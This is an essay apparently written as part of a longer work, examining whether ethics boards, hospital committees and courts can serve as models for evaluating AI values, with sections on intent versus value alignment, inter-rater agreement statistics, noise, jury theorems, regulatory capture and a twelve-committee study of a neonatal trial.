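# Research ethics boards, hospital ethics committees and courts as models for judging AI conduct

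## Three institutions that judge questions of value, and the claim they test

Research ethics boards, hospital ethics committees and courts all judge whether conduct is acceptable. A research ethics board decides whether scientists may carry out a study on people. A hospital ethics committee advises when doctors, patients and families disagree about care, most often at the end of life. Courts settle disputes, and many can also set aside a law or an official act that breaches a constitution, a statute or basic rights, a power called judicial review. Social scientists, doctors and government auditors have studied the decisions of these bodies for decades.

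Universities, hospitals and governments have long asked committees and judges to decide questions of value, and have acted on their answers. This practice bears on the view of some researchers that an AI system should aim to do what its operator intends rather than aim at good values. They argue this partly because an operator can say whether the system carried out an intention, while nobody has comparable authority over human values.

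### Intent alignment, value alignment and the problem of checking

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue, and writers disagree about which goals those are. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition, under which an aligned AI is "trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the operator. This is now called intent alignment, and it concerns the AI's motive, not its success. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges. An AI can also make moral mistakes and still be aligned, because Christiano separates making an AI try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. He concedes that "what H wants" is unclear, and that clarifying it is part of the work.

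Value alignment is the goal that an AI acts on good or widely acceptable values, whatever its operator wants. It conflicts with intent alignment when the operator wants something bad. If someone asks for help emptying an elderly relative's bank account, a purely intent-aligned system tries to do the job well and a value-aligned one refuses. Other targets lie between these two. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, the preferences people's choices reveal, those they would have if they were better informed, their interests, and values.

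In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd argues for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better, to its operator's instructions rather than to human values. Herd argues that nobody is close to knowing what they would want an autonomous, superhuman system to do in the far future, let alone specifying it precisely. An instruction-following system does not require that knowledge. Its operator can ask how it would interpret a command, tell it to check before it does anything consequential, and shut it down and rebuild it if the answers are bad. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when first told to prepare some reports, repeats back which reports, from what sources and by when. The person who gave the instruction is there to correct misunderstandings, but nobody can do the same for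 human values as a whole.

Herd sees risks in instruction-following. It leaves power with whoever gives the orders, which encourages people and states to race for that position, and the wrong people may win. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, another of Herd's posts, calls value alignment the better goal and intent alignment the easier and safer one. By the time of *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve but more confident that developers would rely on it.

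Writers who do not share Herd's conclusion have made points that support it. Gabriel observes that an AI cannot learn what is right simply by studying what people do or believe, since people may be wrong, and that a designer who wants it to learn from a moral expert must first decide who the expert is. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over the decades, and that widely used AI systems may shift the values by which people later judge them. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, but accepts that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic is comparing judgment with rules rather than with operators' intentions,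 but the drawback is the same, since it becomes harder to tell whether the system did as it should.

### Replies to the claim

One reply is that the comparison makes intentions seem easier to check than they are, since, as Großmann notes, nobody can observe them directly either. Other critics accept that intentions are easy enough to check but deny that values are much harder.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) bases this denial on language models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and the post argues that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get a judgment about as reliable as an average person's. The post treats whether the model *cares* about good outcomes as a separate question and leaves it open. This reply to the claim about checking has some force, because a model's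 answer is at least a verdict that someone can use. But the post measures success by agreement with human judgment, so the reply is weaker to the extent that human judgments of value are inconsistent or unsound.

A different reply is to look for a fair way of choosing among values rather than for the correct ones. Gabriel sees the main task as identifying principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection. Großmann finds this more plausible than a search for one true value system but objects that it only moves the difficulty, since somebody must now define a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the related objection that agreement on a procedure can settle who has authority to choose the goals but leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Both objections are compatible with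 fair processes producing verdicts, but they show that such verdicts leave further problems to resolve.

The most direct answer comes from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may disagree about whether an act was morally right while a formal process still exists for deciding whether it was lawful. Societies can therefore reach binding decisions without first reaching moral consensus. Courts follow precedent, weigh competing interests and explain their rulings, and each dispute adds detail to general rules. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with the short lists of principles that AI companies have traditionally written. Those principles often conflict, and the lists give little guidance on what to do when that happens. However, they call conformity with law only a "lower bound" on good conduct, and plenty of lawful conduct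 is bad.

A *value evaluator* is a person, body or procedure that gives a usable verdict on whether conduct was right or acceptable, and not only on whether it followed instructions. A board that asks whether a laboratory's plan exposes people to unacceptable risks is a value evaluator, but an inspector who checks that the laboratory kept to its approved plan is not. The verdict need not be correct, as long as someone can act on it. The original claim that value evaluators are missing can therefore mean two things. If it means that nobody gives usable verdicts on values, it is false, because ethics boards and courts do. It could also mean that nobody gives verdicts on values that deserve the trust we place in an operator's word about what the operator meant. That question is still open, and only evidence about how such bodies perform can settle it.

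### How the institutions are built

The three institutions differ in ways that affect what could be learned from each about judging AI conduct. The table describes courts in general, but only American research boards and hospital committees, which much of the evidence is about.

| | Research ethics board | Hospital ethics committee | Court exercising judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | At least five people of varied background, one of them a non-scientist | No fixed rule; usually clinicians, often with ethicists, lawyers, chaplains or lay people | One or more judges |
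| Who appoints and pays | The university, hospital, agency or company that runs the board | The hospital | The state, through political appointment, election or a career service |
| Question | Are the risks acceptable, the consent adequate and the choice of subjects fair? | What should happen to this patient? | Does this law or official act breach a higher rule? |
| When | Before the study starts, and often again during it | Usually while care is under way | Usually after the act, sometimes before it takes effect |
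| Power | Can forbid | Usually advises only | Can forbid or undo |
| Reasons | Written reasons for a refusal | Often a note in the patient's record | Usually a public written opinion |
| Appeal | Researchers may reply to the board; federal rules create no outside appeal | No standard route; the parties may go to court | To a higher court, until none is left |

### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in Britain. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, about 1,800 American organisations operate some 2,300 boards. Most belong to universities. Others belong to hospitals, government agencies or private organisations, and some are independent, with no affiliation to anyone who conducts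 or sponsors research. Independent boards earn revenue from the studies they review, and their share of reviews of certain investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

A researcher sends the board a protocol, a document setting out what the study will do to whom, and may not enrol anyone until the board approves it. The board can approve the protocol, require changes or refuse it. A majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to review any study that carries more than minimal risk, meaning more than people ordinarily face in daily life or a routine medical examination. The board must review such a study again at least once a year. A single experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies. Members may not review a protocol in which they have a conflict of interest. A refusal is close to final because, under the federal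 rules, the institution's officials cannot approve a study the board has refused, though they can block one it has approved.

The duty to seek approval is limited to research that participating federal agencies support and research on products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. GAO gives the example of a privately funded trial of a new surgical technique, which can fall outside these limits.

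Research ethics boards owe their legal standing to the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to study the natural course of syphilis by observing hundreds of African American men with and without the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men, and the study continued until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions applying for federal health funding for research on people to set up a review board. The Act also created a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for such research: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and weighing harms against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens of research and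 who gains. Under federal rules based on these principles, a board must determine, among other things, that a study minimises risks and selects its subjects fairly. There is no formula for fair selection, so the members have to judge, and this makes a board a value evaluator and more than a compliance office.

### Hospital ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees are more loosely defined, and no federal law has ever required them. Since 1992 the main body that accredits American hospitals has required a "mechanism" for handling ethical disputes, without specifying what it must be. In a history published in AMA Journal of Ethics' *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016), Mark Aulisio reports that about 1 percent of US hospitals had ethics committees in the early 1980s, more than 60 percent by the end of that decade and more than 90 percent by the late 1990s.

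Aulisio's account begins in Seattle, where around 1960 the physician Belding Scribner developed a permanent shunt that let patients with kidney failure undergo repeated dialysis and so live on indefinitely. The city's new treatment centre had 17 places and far more candidates. Doctors could tell who needed dialysis, but medical knowledge couldn't settle who should get it, so Scribner appointed a committee of one surgeon and several lay people, including a minister, a lawyer, a housewife, a banker and a labour leader. They considered age, sex, marital status, income, education, occupation and "future potential". When the press reported this in 1962, the public was appalled, and the group became known as the "God Committee". It met every condition in the definition of a value evaluator. People acted on its verdicts, and some candidates died because of them. Critics were outraged by the standard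 it used, which amounted to ranking people by social worth.

The modern hospital ethics committee grew out of a New Jersey case. In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, lost consciousness after a drug overdose and remained in a vegetative state on a respirator. Her parents came to believe that she would not want to live that way and asked her doctors to remove the respirator. The doctors refused, saying this would be euthanasia. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents and gave a role to a hospital "ethics committee". Accounts differ on how large that role was. Aulisio describes a suggestion that committees might advise in such cases and keep many of them out of court. George Annas and Michael Grodin, writing in the same issue, describe a stronger role. In their account, if the committee agreed that Quinlan had no reasonable prospect of recovering awareness, her doctors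 would be immune from legal liability for removing the respirator.

On either account, the court itself decided the hardest question of value, whether a family may refuse life support on a patient's behalf, and left the committee to make a medical forecast. New Jersey's committees, made up only of neurologists and neurosurgeons, soon took the more accurate name "prognosis committees".

According to Annas and Grodin, no other state's courts copied the grant of immunity. Texas later did something comparable by statute. Its 1999 law lets a hospital withdraw treatment over a family's objection if a committee agrees that the treatment is inappropriate and a notice period passes. Elsewhere committees mostly advise. A full committee commonly meets once a month, which is too slow for a patient in intensive care, so one or two members or a single consultant usually handle live cases, a service known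 as ethics consultation. Annas and Grodin, who have both served on such committees, report that some doctors find the advice very hard to reject, because a doctor who ignores it and harms the patient invites a lawsuit. In their experience, most of what reaches a committee as an ethical dispute is a failure of communication that a well-run conversation can resolve. Much of the committees' work is therefore mediation, and success at mediation is weak evidence of skill at judging values.

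### Courts

Courts have the strongest powers of the three and the most formal protection from the people they judge. American federal judges hold office for life unless removed for misconduct, and Congress may not cut their pay, but many state judges must win elections. The US Supreme Court claimed the power to disregard an unconstitutional statute in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, and courts in many other countries now have a similar power. Courts more often review administrative decisions, as when someone who has been refused a permit or a benefit asks a judge whether the agency acted within the law. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the general rules for this review.

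Judges decide questions of law, but they face questions of value because constitutions and statutes use words such as "cruel", "reasonable" and "equal", and because rights can conflict. When a measure limits a right, many courts apply a proportionality test, asking whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim and whether it limits the right more than that aim requires. Kolt and colleagues particularly emphasize the duty to give reasons. In American administrative law, the legality of an agency's decision can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it. Kolt and colleagues argue that this duty partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials decide, because others can later inspect and challenge the stated reasons.

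Courts also review ethics committees. Some American hospitals once required a panel of doctors to concur before a colleague could perform an abortion. In *Doe v. Bolton* (1973), the Supreme Court held that such a requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the rights of pregnant women and their doctors. (The Court overruled the underlying abortion right in 2022.) In the 1980s, as Annas and Grodin recount, courts threw out the Reagan administration's "Baby Doe" rules on treating newborns with disabilities, holding that such decisions belong to parents, with guidance from the child's doctor. In both disputes the judges ruled on who was entitled to decide, which is often easier to settle than what the right decision would be.

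Courts differ from research boards in timing as much as in power. A board judges a study before anyone knows how it will turn out, whereas a court usually knows the outcome and must avoid letting it bias the verdict. Großmann notes that negligence law addresses this by judging an act on what was knowable at the time.

### The questions for the record

The test for these bodies is whether evaluators who face the same case agree more often than they would by chance. If one board approves a protocol and another refuses it, each researcher has a usable verdict, but the verdict may depend more on the board than on the study.

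Agreement among an institution's members doesn't show that their judgments are right. The members of the Seattle committee could have agreed on every patient and still have used a standard that most people now reject. Correctness is harder to measure than agreement because there is seldom a known right answer to check against, so researchers often have to ask instead whether review leaves research subjects, patients or litigants better off.

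These institutions may not stay independent. A university runs the board that reviews its own professors, a hospital appoints the committee that advises on its own patients, and some judges need campaign donations. An evaluator can be consistent and still systematically favour whoever pays or appoints it.

A research board can read a written protocol and question the scientist who wrote it, and a court has months to hear two opposing sides in a single dispute. Someone who wanted to use these institutions' methods to judge the conduct of an AI system would have to say which of those conditions the verdicts depend on.

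## What agreement, error and capture mean, and how they are measured

Two boards that approve most protocols will often agree, even if neither has read them. To find out whether the boards apply a common standard, a researcher has to subtract the agreement that their approval rates alone would produce.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two research ethics boards review the same 100 protocols, and each approves 80. Both approve 65 and both refuse 5, so they agree on 70. They would agree almost as often if each board approved protocols at random, giving every protocol an 80 percent chance. A protocol would then have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of two approvals and a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of two refusals, so the boards would agree on about 68.

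The usual statistic for agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa (κ), for which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which the boards beat chance, and the denominator is the most by which they could have beaten it. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On a common scale of verbal labels, 0.06 counts as "slight".

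Chance agreement is calculated from each rater's own approval rate, as *Beyond kappa* explains, so the same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. If the two boards had each approved 50 protocols and still agreed on 70, chance would account for only 50 of the matches and kappa would be 0.40.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two boards that each approve 95 of 100 protocols and agree on 90 have a kappa of about −0.05, because boards approving at random at the same rate would be expected to agree on 90.5. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports two criticisms of this. The boards may approve so many protocols because they correctly recognise that most are acceptable, and kappa treats this shared expertise as luck. The chance model is also unrealistic, because people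 do not judge at random. Both criticisms are fair, but the 90 percent agreement conceals the fact that these boards never refused the same protocol, which the low kappa reflects. It is therefore best to report both figures. Ranking institutions by kappa is unwise because values from different studies are not reliably comparable, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

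### Disparity and inconsistency

Kappa requires two verdicts on the same case. Trial courts almost never produce them, because one judge decides each case, so researchers compare judges' averages instead. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix, and a large difference in averages (a disparity) must come from the judges. But a disparity doesn't show how often two judges would decide the same case differently.

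Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, defines inconsistency as the probability that two randomly chosen judges would reach different decisions in a randomly chosen case. If two judges each find for the plaintiff half the time, the disparity between their rates is zero, but they might agree on every case or on none.

Averages still limit how inconsistent two judges can be. If they decide the same cases and find for plaintiffs in proportions *p* and *q* of them, they must disagree in at least |*p* − *q*| of the cases. They can disagree in at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. The minimum occurs when the lenient judge sides with every plaintiff the strict judge sides with, plus some others. The maximum occurs when their decisions for plaintiffs overlap as little as possible. For two boards that each approve 80 percent of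 protocols, the limits are 0 and 40 percent. The pair described above disagree on 30 percent, which is much nearer the maximum.

Fischman tests how much can be learned about judges' disagreement from their averages, using two US Supreme Court justices who vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in a liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. Those averages are consistent with any rate of disagreement from 33 to 91 percent, and the actual rate was 41 percent. When judges sit alone, nobody can observe how often they would disagree on the same cases. Among New York immigration judges who decided at least 50 Chinese applicants' asylum claims in 2003, approval rates ran from 2 to 89 percent. Even with a disparity that large, Fischman could only narrow the average inconsistency to between 29 and 52 percent. If a reform brought the judges'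 averages closer together, it might still be impossible to tell whether inconsistency had fallen.

AI judges raise the same difficulty. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI models that grade written submissions, varied the method of judging and the software around one model. The combination of the two explained 0.0 percent of the variance in average scores but clearly affected which submissions received a different ruling.

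Fischman also asks what disparity implies about mistakes. A case is indeterminate if the law does not require one particular result, and a decision is an error if it conflicts with a result that the law does require. Suppose seven judges find for plaintiffs in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of comparable cases. If every case has one right answer, at least 12.9 percent of their decisions must be wrong. That minimum assumes that the middle judge, at 30 percent, never errs. If none of the seven ever errs, at least half the cases must be indeterminate, because the judges at 10 and 60 percent would decide at least half of them differently. A mix of error and indeterminacy is also possible, and it is impossible to tell from the decisions alone which is true.

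Disagreement between ethics boards can also be read in two ways. People who think there is a correct limit to the risk a study may impose will see it as error, while those who think reasonable people can set that limit differently will see much of it as legitimate discretion. Even on the second view, the decision a researcher receives depends on which board happens to review the study.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

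*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, classifies inconsistency by its source. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports the book's definition of "noise" as variability in judgments that should be identical. To measure it, a researcher gives several judges the same cases and records their answers in a table. In this example, two judges sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster.

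| | Burglar | Fraudster | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Judge B | 2 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |

Judge A is harsher on average by two years, which puts each judge one year away from their joint average of 3.5. That one year is the *level noise*. If the judges differed only in level, A would be two years harsher on both offenders. In fact A is four years harsher on the burglar and no harsher on the fraudster, so every sentence is one year away from what the levels predict. This is *pattern noise*, and it arises because judges respond differently to particular kinds of case. The two add up as squares, according to *Precision in the Face of Noise*:

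system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The total for these judges is √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 years.

Some pattern noise is stable, as when a judge always takes burglary more seriously than colleagues do. The rest is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure. Judge A might have given the burglar five years on another day. The only way to detect occasion noise is to show the same person the same case twice. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later reviewed the same cases again. On 17 of the cases, at least 10 percent of the answers changed.

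A disparity between judges' averages reflects only level noise, so a guideline that brings those averages together may leave the judges just as far apart on individual cases.

Judges who answer questionnaires about invented cases have nothing at stake. A University of Cambridge article on recent doctoral research notes that studies using such questionnaires may mistake inattention for inconsistency. That research, *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026), used a long Polish exam for early-career judges, who had good reason to concentrate.

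### How noise relates to error

Noise is one part of error, and the other is bias, the average distance of the judgments from the right answer:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for the burglar is three years. The judges gave six and two, an average of four, so the bias is one year. Each sentence is two years from the average, so the noise is two years. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 1 + 4 = 5. An observer who thinks the burglar deserved eight years would calculate 16 + 4 = 20. Noise adds 4 in both calculations, even though the bias differs.

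Dlugos and colleagues class sentencing as an "evaluative" judgment, one with no true value to check it against. Researchers can measure the noise in sentencing, but they can't measure its bias without first taking a side on what offenders deserve.

Reducing noise makes graded judgments, such as criminal sentences, more accurate whatever the right answer is, as long as the average stays the same, but it can make yes-or-no verdicts less accurate. Suppose seven of ten boards would approve a dangerous study and three would refuse it. If training persuades the three to follow the majority, the noise disappears and all ten boards approve the study. Fischman gives an extreme example, a court whose two judges decide every case identically and wrongly. Adding a third judge who is always right makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

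Statisticians call agreement between raters *reliability* and agreement with a known standard *validity*. Most studies of ethics boards and courts measure only reliability because they have no such standard. If the cases have right answers, low reliability means that some decisions are wrong, since boards that contradict each other can't both be right. But high reliability doesn't show that the decisions are right.

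### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Institutions often appoint a committee when they doubt individual judgment. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each member, judging independently, has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the committee grows.

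If five members are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five members are right, which are about 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 percent. With 25 such members, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the five is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 32 percent of the time, so the committee does worse than a single member would.

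Real committees violate the independence condition even when members vote secretly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that anything that influences several votes, including shared evidence, training or concepts, can make them go wrong together. Members of an ethics board all read the same protocol, written by the person who wants approval. Suppose each member judges correctly 70 percent of the time on the three-quarters of protocols that are clear, but 30 percent of the time on the quarter that are misleading. Each member is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but adding members helps far less than it would if their errors were independent.

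| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

The loss is small for a board of ordinary size. But adding members can never raise the board's accuracy above 75 percent, because the majority on a large board will nearly always misjudge the quarter of studies that are misleading. Better information about the studies would improve accuracy more than adding members would.

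Deference does similar damage. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann consider a group whose members sometimes copy an opinion leader instead of judging for themselves. If members and leader are each right 60 percent of the time, a large group can tolerate a copying rate of up to one in six. Above that rate, the majority tends to be wrong whenever the leader is, and adding voters doesn't make the group more accurate than its leader.

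A more basic difficulty is that the theorem is meaningless unless there is a correct answer, and some critics say that political and moral choices have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a standard constructed by a society can supply the correct answer, which need not be a moral fact independent of all human opinion. The standard must exist before the committee meets and must not depend on how the committee votes. This reply works fairly well when a board asks whether a consent form tells patients what the rules require, but less well when it asks whether a risk is worth taking, if each member would answer by their own standard. In that case, a majority vote shows which view is more common among the members but gives no further evidence that the view is right.

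The assumption that members are right more often than not is also harder to defend when they judge values. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that systematic error is unstable, because a person who learned of it could reverse every judgment. But this requires someone to discover the error. A weather forecaster who is usually wrong finds out within days, whereas a committee that ranks patients by social worth, as Seattle's did, may learn of its mistake only from outsiders.

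### The doctrinal paradox

A committee's verdict can depend on how it combines its members' opinions, even when those opinions are clear. Suppose a three-member board must approve a study if and only if the study's risks are acceptable and its consent process is adequate.

| | Risks acceptable? | Consent adequate? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | No | Yes | No |
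| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on the study, they refuse it by two to one. If they vote on each criterion and then apply the rule, they approve it, because each criterion passes by two to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, which originates in *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986). That paper's example was a contract case before three judges. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) reports that legal scholars have not found a clear-cut solution. Voting on the result respects each judge's final opinion, while voting on the issues gives the court a coherent rationale.

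With three members and two criteria, there are 64 possible patterns of opinion. The two voting methods give different results in six of them, and in all six the board approves the study if it votes on each criterion but refuses it if it votes on the study as a whole. A chair who wants an approval therefore has a reason to propose voting by criterion. Two boards whose members hold identical opinions could also reach opposite verdicts by using different methods, and an outside researcher would record this as disagreement about ethics.

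The board could avoid the conflict by requiring unanimity on every question, but then any one member could block a study. Even this fails if the members must also vote on whether approval should depend on exactly these two criteria. Mongin treats the court case this way and sets out a theorem that covers it. The theorem assumes that the group's answers are always complete and free of contradiction, that the group accepts whatever all its members accept, and that its answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question. The only rule that meets these conditions is to let one member decide everything. In practice, committees relax the last condition, for example by letting their views on the criteria settle the verdict. That is a reasonable choice, but the board should make it before it sees the case.

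Recruiting more consistent individuals does not necessarily help either. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* proves a related result for judges, who count as inconsistent if their rankings of possible outcomes run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Under standard assumptions about fair voting, no voting rule guarantees that a court's rankings become more consistent when its judges' rankings do.

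### Capture and its routes

Capture is a lasting tilt of an evaluator's decisions toward those who pay, appoint or supply it, with or without dishonesty, whereas the errors described so far have no particular direction. The modern theory begins with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulated industry has much at stake and is well organised, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

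Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modelled a less crude mechanism in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), in which a regulator knows more about a firm than the legislature does and can gain by keeping quiet. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserved the word "capture" for cases in which the industry intends to bias regulation in its favour and acts to do so. This stricter test guards against calling every decision that favours the industry capture. But bias matters to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict, even if nobody intended it.

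Payment is the most obvious route to capture, since a sponsor dissatisfied with an independent research ethics board can take its next study, and the fee, to another board. Appointment can have the same effect, since a hospital that chooses the members of its ethics committee can decline to reappoint a troublesome one. Control of information is a less obvious route. A board that knows a study only from the researcher's description may be fair and still approve too much, because the researcher decides what the description includes.

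When sponsors can choose their evaluator, a system can become more lenient overall even if no evaluator changes its standard. Suppose two fee-charging boards start with equal business. One refuses 30 percent of studies and the other refuses 10 percent, and each refused sponsor takes its next study to the other board. The more lenient board's share of business eventually rises to three-quarters, which raises the overall approval rate from 80 to 85 percent.

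Kappa cannot reveal capture, because boards that all favour sponsors agree closely with one another. Capture is a bias in the noise equation, and there is usually no agreed right answer to measure it against. Researchers can instead compare evaluators who have a tie to the interested party with evaluators who don't, such as boards funded by sponsors' fees and boards funded by universities. A difference on comparable cases is evidence that the tie affects judgments, though it doesn't show which group is closer to the right standard. The comparison is also unreliable if sponsors send different kinds of study to each type of board.

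### How inconsistency rewards evaluator shopping

Inconsistency can undermine an evaluator's independence when one side can choose the evaluator or try again after a refusal, because random errors then favour that side. Suppose each board independently has a 30 percent chance of passing a certain kind of bad proposal. A sponsor that may try three boards in turn fails only if all three refuse. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the proposal gets through about 66 percent of the time. With ten boards the figure is 97 percent, even if no member is corrupt or unusually lenient.

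The calculation assumes that the boards' errors are independent. If all the boards applied the same standard in the same way, the 30 percent of bad proposals that passed one board would also pass the others, and further attempts would not help. Sponsors benefit from disagreement between boards, and those with bad proposals benefit most. If each board passes 90 percent of good proposals, three attempts raise a good proposal's chance of approval by about 10 percentage points and a bad proposal's by about 36.

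A rule that all three boards must approve would cut the bad proposals' success rate to about 3 percent, but only 73 percent of good proposals would pass. Sharing the record of earlier refusals is a less restrictive safeguard that at least lets the next board know what it is overruling. It also lets outsiders see how many bad proposals go ahead after being refused. Without shared records, each board's files would accurately show that it had refused 70 percent of the bad proposals it received, and outsiders would have to follow proposals from one board to the next to discover that most had gone ahead.

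## Identical cases put before several boards, consultants or judges

Researchers can observe inconsistency directly by showing the same case to several evaluators. Some have sent one application to many boards at once. Others have asked a second committee to review files that a first committee had already decided, or have compared how local boards handled a medical study that needed approval at every participating hospital. Most of this work concerns research ethics boards. The amount of disagreement found depends heavily on whether one counts only opposite verdicts or also the changes that boards demand before they approve.

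### One trial before twelve English committees

The most realistic staged test used a genuine plan for a trial on premature babies. Doctors disagree about whether to stop milk feeds while such a baby receives a blood transfusion. Some worry that feeding then raises the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that kills about a third of the very premature babies who develop it. Others think stopping is more dangerous. British hospitals do both. Gale, Hyde and Modi planned to compare the two practices in about 4,500 babies and sent an identical application to 12 committees, as they describe in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016). The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics committees in England, helped to arrange this. The committees had agreed in advance to take part in an exercise of this kind, but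 their members did not know that this application was part of one.

The researchers wanted to test four features of the design. They would take all their data from existing electronic records. The information sheet for parents was only two pages long and included a sentence suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it. Consent was "opt-out", meaning staff would explain the trial to parents and enrol the baby unless the parents objected. When a committee challenged one of these features, the researchers defended it with standardised answers, but they gave way on other matters.

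Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it, all three because of opt-out consent. One called it "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, but not in this one. Four of the nine committees that approved the trial raised no concern about opt-out consent. A fifth first said that it did "not seem to be ethical", but changed its mind when the researchers sent more evidence.

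Two of these 12 committees picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts 41 percent of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs), which is Fischman's measure of inconsistency applied to a single case. An applicant refused by one committee would have found nine of the other 11 willing to approve. Gale and colleagues advise refused researchers to apply to another committee with a detailed justification, and they note that HRA guidance allows it. Such an application works as an appeal if the first committee was wrong and is evaluator shopping otherwise, but the vote of nine to three doesn't show whether the first committee was wrong.

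The committees agreed much more on the rest of the design. None objected to the use of electronic records. Ten objected to the sentence about risk outside the trial, and the nine that approved accepted a milder version, which said that taking part "may confer non-specific benefits". One committee wanted the information sheet rewritten to follow official guidance, and another found the same two pages too long and complex, but both dropped the point after hearing from the researchers. The disagreement that remained after discussion was over a question of principle, whether a parent's failure to object counts as consent.

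Two of the three committees that refused did so even though the researchers had attended their meetings to discuss the trial. The 12 committees may not have been typical, because the HRA had asked 88 to take part and 61 declined without giving reasons. Gale and colleagues had a stake in the decision as the applicants, but they may be right that the three committees gave too little weight to the views of the parents and clinicians who had helped to design the trial and who considered opt-out consent appropriate.

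### Exercises that the committees knew about

The HRA runs its own comparisons, which it calls "shared ethical debates". It sends a real application that has already been reviewed to 15 or 20 committees and compares the minutes of their meetings. An English committee can give a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one, or a provisional one with a list of points the researchers must address first. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises alongside the minutes from the premature-baby trial. One exercise used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other used a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with a parent. The last column of the table is calculated from the split of opinions.

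| Application | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusion | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |
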